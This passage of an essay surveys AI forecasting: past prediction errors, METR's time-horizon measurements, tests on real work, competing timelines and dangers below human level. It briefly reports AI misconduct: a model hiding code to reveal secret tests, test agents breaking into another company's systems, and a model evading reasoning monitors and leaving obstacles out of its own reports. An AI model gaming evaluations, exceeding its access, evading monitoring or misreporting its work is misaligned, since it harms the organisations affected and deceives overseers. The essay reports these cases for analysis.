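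That comparison was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, could not find a column in Armstrong and Sotala's data that separated experts from non-experts. They had apparently used a column that recorded how each prediction was justified, where "expert authority" meant that somebody had relied on expert intuition. Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec and several others appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the error.

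Armstrong then sorted the predictions made since 2000 by who had made them:

| Group | Predicted human-level AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted it in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

So the groups did differ, although each was small. The table cannot show who was right. People who expect general AI soon have more reason to work on it, so the first group may have been optimistic before becoming experts.

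Published predictions are also an unusual sample. In 1972 the computer scientist Donald Michie surveyed 67 colleagues, and most did not expect human-level AI until well into the 21st century. People remember Simon and Newell partly because they were more confident than their field. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* adds that predictions a century apart cannot all be accurate, but taken together they may still contain information.

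Expertise looks slightly more useful in forecasts about particular tasks. Coulom, who built Go programs, came much closer than Hut, who only played the game. The specialists in the 2022 tournament did better than the superforecasters, though neither group did well. But Simon and Newell built their own chess program and were still wrong by 30 years. Building a system seems to help people predict its next few improvements, but it may make them too optimistic about later progress.

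Armstrong and Sotala distinguish between grind and insight. People can predict fairly well how long a job will take when it needs only money and hard work, such as fitting more transistors on a chip. They are bad at predicting when someone will have a new idea, which is why few mathematicians put a date on the solution to a famous problem. Vision in 1966 needed new ideas as well as faster computers. Since about 2012, much of the progress in AI has come from larger networks, more data and more computing power, which is closer to grind. A forecast that extends this trend depends on the assumption that no new idea is needed. In a follow-up paper, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) found that experts tended to be overconfident and that explicit models did better than expert judgement.

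### From past tasks to future ones

Optimists sometimes argue that every task people called impossible has fallen, so the remaining ones will fall too. Even under generous assumptions, the conclusion is weaker than it sounds. Suppose that 12 tasks out of 12 have fallen, that the remaining tasks are of the same general kind, and that beforehand any success rate from 0% to 100% was equally likely. An old rule of probability then gives the chance that the next *m* tasks will all fall:

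13 ÷ (13 + *m*)

This is 93% for one more task but only 57% for ten more, and human-level AI requires success in most intellectual tasks.

The remaining tasks probably differ in kind from those machines have already mastered. People who design tests choose tasks that look just out of reach and are easy to score. Chess, Go and FrontierMath all have clear results. A task that nobody knows how to score rarely becomes a test, so machines' continued failure at it goes unrecorded.

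AI forecasts have been too late as well as too early, which weakens the sceptics' reverse argument that today's must be too early because past ones always were. Chess took four times as long as Simon and Newell expected, and good translation took about ten times as long as the Georgetown researchers expected. But the olympiad medal came three years after forecasters had typically put it eight to 13 years away, and computers beat the best Go players in about a fifth of the hundred years Hut suggested. Adding a long delay to every forecast would have worked well until about 2010 and badly since.

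Failed forecasts count against the methods behind them. Simon, Brin and the Georgetown researchers all inferred a general ability from an impressive demonstration, and anyone who does the same today deserves the same suspicion. Forecasters who extrapolate from several years of measurements make a different error when the trend speeds up or slows down. They need to ask what was driving the trend and whether it will continue.

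Feedback is probably one influence on how hard a task is for machines. A computer can play a million games of Go or check thousands of formal proofs overnight, so a system can learn from its mistakes quickly. A head teacher may wait years to see whether a school improves after a timetable change, and even then may not know whether the timetable was the cause.

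## How close are present systems to human level, and does the threat wait for it?

AI systems in late 2026 are strongest at tasks that a computer can check, and weaker at those that require judgement. In late November, Zvi's *AI #196* reported that Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. If experts confirm that the Lean version states the hypothesis correctly, the proof will be one of the great results of mathematics. Yet when METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, asked models to design new evaluations for its researchers, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

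### Time horizons

METR introduced the best-known measure of progress in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it would complete half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method:

1. Skilled people do a range of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks as fast as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so one hour and four hours average to two.
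2. The model attempts each task six times, and a computer marks the results.
3. METR fits a curve that gives the model's chance of success at tasks of any length.
4. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the 50% horizon, and the length at which it crosses 80% is the 80% horizon.

For Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its chart in May 2026, the 50% horizon was at least 16 hours and the 80% horizon three or four hours. If the two figures were exactly 16 and four, the curve would be

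chance of success = 16 ÷ (16 + *t*)

where *t* is the number of hours a person needs. The model would then complete 29% of tasks that take a 40-hour week, and it would reach 99% only on tasks of about ten minutes. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one accurately would take many more very short tasks.

The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the AI works. When AI agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people. The human times come from people new to the project, who may need far longer than an employee who already knows the code. A 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and the AI's chance on any one task can be much higher or lower. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so running it again would help only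 with that last group.

METR considers any time-horizon estimate above 16 hours unreliable, mainly because it had too few long tasks. It needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks that it passes to estimate the model's horizon, and the best models were passing nearly everything. METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a range of five to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

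Cheating also makes time horizons harder to measure. In June, METR (2026) caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with its standard set-up. In one task, the model hid code in a trial submission to reveal the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code that described the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended so heavily on how METR treated such runs that METR did not trust the estimate.

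METR published a new set of longer and more open-ended tasks on 20 November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, describe these tasks as evidence about AI's ability to speed up AI research. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, repeats a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that would take a person about a working week, and that time horizons double every 3.6 months. But people have not done most of the new tasks, so their lengths are mainly estimates, and the one-week figure is less secure than the 16-hour one.

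The rate of growth is more certain than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error as big as the usual difference between two people would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3, so a 16-hour horizon could be anywhere from seven to 37 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. It could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

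In *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025), Gary Marcus praised the care that went into METR's tasks but objected to rating a problem's difficulty by how long an expert takes, because people and machines find different things hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, checked this with 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Among tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes, the human time made almost no difference to how hard a task was for AI, which supports Marcus. Outside that range, longer tasks were steadily harder. So a model needs much less improvement to get from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks than from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold jumps.

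A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 50 times a working week, so going from week-long to year-long tasks takes 5.6 doublings. These would take 20 months at 3.6 months each, or a little over three years at seven months each, the average that METR found for 2019 to 2025. On that extrapolation, sometime between 2028 and 2030 some model would have an even chance of completing year-long software tasks. These tasks would still have clear instructions and an answer that a computer can mark.

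### From test tasks to real work

Nathan Witkin argues that performance on such tasks is almost no evidence of whether AI will replace people at work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin lists differences between the tasks and real work that METR itself had acknowledged: the tasks involve no other agents, few limits on resources, and hardly any mistakes that cannot be undone.

Tests on real work give worse results, though "almost nothing" is too strong. Epoch AI tried six models on work that its own staff do. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its general index of AI capabilities (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

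The most detailed figures come from OpenAI's own *Research acceleration* (2026), which estimates how often coding agents complete research tasks without help. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. By October, the agents completed the longer tasks more often than they had completed the shorter ones in March. The rates varied greatly with the kind of work, as further figures in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) also show.

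| Work at OpenAI | Success rate without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code to run models for users | 25% |

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the author and investor Ramez Naam uses the same data to argue that the famous charts exaggerate the length of tasks AI agents can complete. He estimates how long tasks can be before agents complete fewer than 80% of them. His figures are about nine minutes at Google and, after allowing for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

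Part of that gap comes from whose time is measured. METR times outsiders, and an expert who knows the project may need only a tenth as long, so a ten-hour task on METR's scale could be a one-hour task at OpenAI. The rest of the gap matters less if real-world horizons grow as fast as test horizons, because a 33-fold increase would then take only five doublings, or about a year and a half. Naam finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly than this from June to October. However, researchers tend to give agents harder jobs as the agents improve, and OpenAI warns that this may have changed the mix of tasks. If so, the agents could be improving faster than their success rate suggests.

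Reliability is the most obvious thing present systems still lack. Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* argues that a 50% success rate is very useful to a programmer who checks the results and keeps the good ones, but disastrous if the work goes straight to a customer. Commercial use without checking requires a success rate somewhere between 95% and 99.9%.

Learning from few examples is harder to judge, because models now do it well in some settings. A system loses points on ARC-AGI-3 for using more moves than people need, so GPT-6.2's perfect score means it worked out unfamiliar games in about as few moves as people. Training can also need very little data if the model already has the ability. In 2025 Yiping Wang and colleagues trained a small language model on a single mathematics problem, and its score on a standard test rose from 36% to 73.6%. The model cannot have learned that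 much mathematics from one problem, so the training must mostly have drawn out what it had already learned from a great deal of text.

Andrew Lampinen and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in 2025 that models could reverse an unfamiliar statement far more reliably when it was in their prompt than when they had been trained on it. A model that reads "femps are more dangerous than glons" in its prompt can conclude that glons are less dangerous than femps, but it may miss this if it learned the sentence in training.

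Language models have difficulty retaining what they learn on the job because their weights normally stay fixed once they are in use. An employee usually remembers a correction days later, but a model keeps it only if some software saves a note and shows it again. In October 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues scored models against the abilities of a well-educated adult in ten areas. GPT-5 got 57% overall and zero for storing new long-term memories. Newer systems take better notes, which may be enough for many jobs but are less likely to be enough for a skill that nobody can put into words, such as sensing when a client is about to leave.

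Independent research involves all these difficulties, and researchers must also choose what to study. In METR's November tests, models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But models are improving: METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year earlier were clearly below it. At OpenAI, the researchers who refine models and make them safe said people had come up with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Those who do the initial training said they had worked out some of their main ideas with an AI agent. One thought he was still better at telling which ideas deserved attention, but was not at all sure that this would last.

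### What forecasters are forecasting

Published dates for human-level AI run from the late 2020s to the next century. The forecasters are often predicting different things.

| Forecaster | What has to happen | Middle estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | AI can replace an AI company's whole coding staff | About 2028 to 2030 |
| Metaculus, July 2026, "weakly general AI" | One system passes a conversation test, a common-sense test and a school mathematics exam, and plays an old video game | 2028 |
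| Metaculus, July 2026, "first general AI system" | One system passes a two-hour conversation test, assembles a model car, answers exam questions in many subjects and writes programs | 2032 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 survey, tasks | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, June 2026 | AI outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
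| AI Impacts, 2023 survey, occupations | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2116 |

The clearest evidence that wording affects forecasts comes from AI Impacts' survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Their forecast date for human-level AI moved by 69 years depending on whether the question was about tasks or occupations. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close, and the two answers cannot both express the same settled view. AI Impacts has since given a date of 2042, which is five years earlier, but that change is much smaller than the effect of the wording.

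The experts' date of 2050 also assumes that such AI will arrive before 2100. They put the chance of that at 80%, so a forecaster with exactly these views would give it half that chance, 40%, of arriving by 2050.

Under the strictest definitions, AI reaches human level only when it can match people in every occupation. AI could replace programmers in 2029 and still do worse than a good family therapist in 2049, in which case the AI Futures Project and the Forecasting Research Institute's experts would both be right. But the two groups still disagree, because the AI Futures forecasters expect automated coders to speed up AI research so much that the other abilities follow soon afterwards.

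The best evidence about such a speed-up is a METR report of 5 November on Anthropic, which Zvi quotes at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation and attributed most of the current acceleration to AI. It saw nothing that would clearly stop progress from accelerating further in the next 12 months, though it was not confident of this.

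The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* adds that staff with access to the best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. That can be consistent with a doubling. Suppose a ten-week project has six weeks of work that AI speeds up 12 times and four weeks of waiting for experiments and deciding what to try. The six weeks shrink to half a week, so the project takes four and a half weeks and is only 2.2 times as fast. Further gains would have to come mostly from shortening the other four weeks.

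There is also evidence of a much smaller effect. OpenAI's version of Epoch's capabilities index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. That is 17% faster than the 14 points a year Epoch measured for the field since late 2024, well short of a doubling. Naam notes that some of Anthropic's improvement came from catching up with its rivals, and that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of the acceleration to higher spending.

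Yann LeCun doubts that faster work on language models would lead to human-level AI, because he thinks text cannot give them the world model they lack. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and he estimates that the optic nerves carry about two million bytes a second. The child has therefore received about 10¹⁴ bytes of visual data, roughly as much as all the text used to train the largest models. LeCun concludes that AI must learn from video and similar data, and he left Meta to start a company that works on this.

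Children born blind receive almost none of those bytes and still grow up intelligent, so large amounts of visual data cannot be essential to intelligence. LeCun could answer that these children learn about the world by touch and movement, which language models also lack. His argument is strongest for robots, but it is less convincing for research mathematics, where systems built on language models have advanced furthest.

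Marcus argues that neural networks do well near their training examples and fail unpredictably further away, and he wants to combine them with systems that reason explicitly with symbols. Lean is one such system, and people can take a 76,000-line proof from a language model seriously because Lean has checked it. The success in mathematics is therefore evidence for his proposal as well as for the models' ability. It gives less support to the view that human-level AI is a long way off, because developers are already building such combinations.

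### Danger below human level

A machine can be dangerous without matching people at everything. It needs enough ability in one harmful area, and either people who want to use it for harm or a tendency to cause harm without being asked.

The International AI Safety Report is the closest thing to an official summary of the evidence. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl write in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that it is backed by 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD. Its 2026 edition, published in February, describes dangers from systems that nobody would call human-level. It reports that an AI agent finished among the top 5% of teams in a major cybersecurity competition, and that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

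The companies' ratings have risen since then. Under OpenAI's 2025 safety framework, a model is "Critical" in cybersecurity if it could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at that level. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's assessment that both of these later models are also Critical in cybersecurity. In the same assessment, GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released to rate "High" for AI self-improvement, a level Sol did not reach.

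GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI rated at the highest level of danger it defines, is one of the models that failed to meet Epoch's standard for an employee. If both assessments are right, a system can reach that level of danger before it can do an office job. The rating concerns what the model could do without safeguards. OpenAI was rating its own model, but a company has little reason to exaggerate a rating that restricts how it can sell its product.

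Unreliability protects people less from attacks than it protects their jobs. Suppose that an agent has a 5% chance of breaking into any one company. No employer would accept work of that quality. An attacker who tries 60 similar companies will get into at least one with a probability of

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

The attempts would not be fully independent, since a flaw that one company has fixed is likely to be fixed at others. Defenders may also notice the failed attempts. Still, the attacker loses little by discarding 57 bad results, just as a programmer loses little by discarding bad code.

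Systems can also do harm that their users did not intend. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Even if Searle is right that computers have no real desires, the break-in still happened. According to OpenAI's assessment, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading the monitoring of its reasoning in some tests, and both new models were more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on their own work. These habits would be worrying even in systems far below human level.

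### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think AI will change the world, but slowly. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) distinguishes AI methods from the products built on them, and both from the long process in which people and organisations change how they work. Benchmarks measure the methods, but most of AI's effects come from that long process.

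Their historical example is electricity. Factories took nearly 40 years to benefit much from electric motors, because owners first had to rearrange their buildings and production lines and train their workers. AI has gained users quickly by comparison. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Those figures are two years old, and use at the AI companies has since grown sharply. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used agents costing about $2,400 a day.

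Safety concerns slow adoption further where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool meant to warn hospitals of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Researchers found that it missed two thirds of cases. Experiences like this make hospitals cautious, and regulators can require caution from hospitals that would otherwise take more risk.

Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power, the ability to change one's surroundings. A very capable system has little power if it has no access to money, machinery or important computers. Its owners can limit its permissions, log what it does, require a person's approval for serious actions and shut it down. These controls don't depend on giving the system good goals. Companies already use similar methods to stop dishonest employees from stealing money.

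They treat misuse in a similar way. It is hard to build a model that never helps criminals, because whether a persuasive email is harmful depends on who sends it. They would put more effort into defences that protect the targets, such as email filters, and into finding software flaws before attackers do. Stronger AI also helps defenders do this.

The argument that AI will be adopted slowly is persuasive about the economy, but weaker where nobody has to reorganise before using AI. A hospital may need ten years to introduce an AI system safely, but a criminal can use one to attack the hospital as soon as it is available. AI companies are also the first to use their own systems, so slow adoption elsewhere does not hold back their research. Defences, too, only work if people put them in place. The agents that broke into Hugging Face came from a company that knew how to restrict them.

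In a follow-up essay in September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor explained that they count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, and that the word does not mean trivial or predictable. They expect AI to cause serious harm, but think governments and companies will have time to respond.

Two months later they published a list of points on which they agree with the AI Futures Project. Both sides think AI will remain a normal technology until someone builds a very strong form of general AI, and that such a system would not be normal if it came in the next few years. Both expect models to pass most existing benchmarks soon while still failing at some everyday tasks. METR's results in November therefore did not surprise Kapoor, and he welcomed the move to more open-ended tests.

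The two sides also agree that AI should not control critical systems, and that governments should watch for companies secretly using AI to accelerate their own research. This is currently hard to detect from outside a company. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages on Anthropic, but before the public could read it, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.
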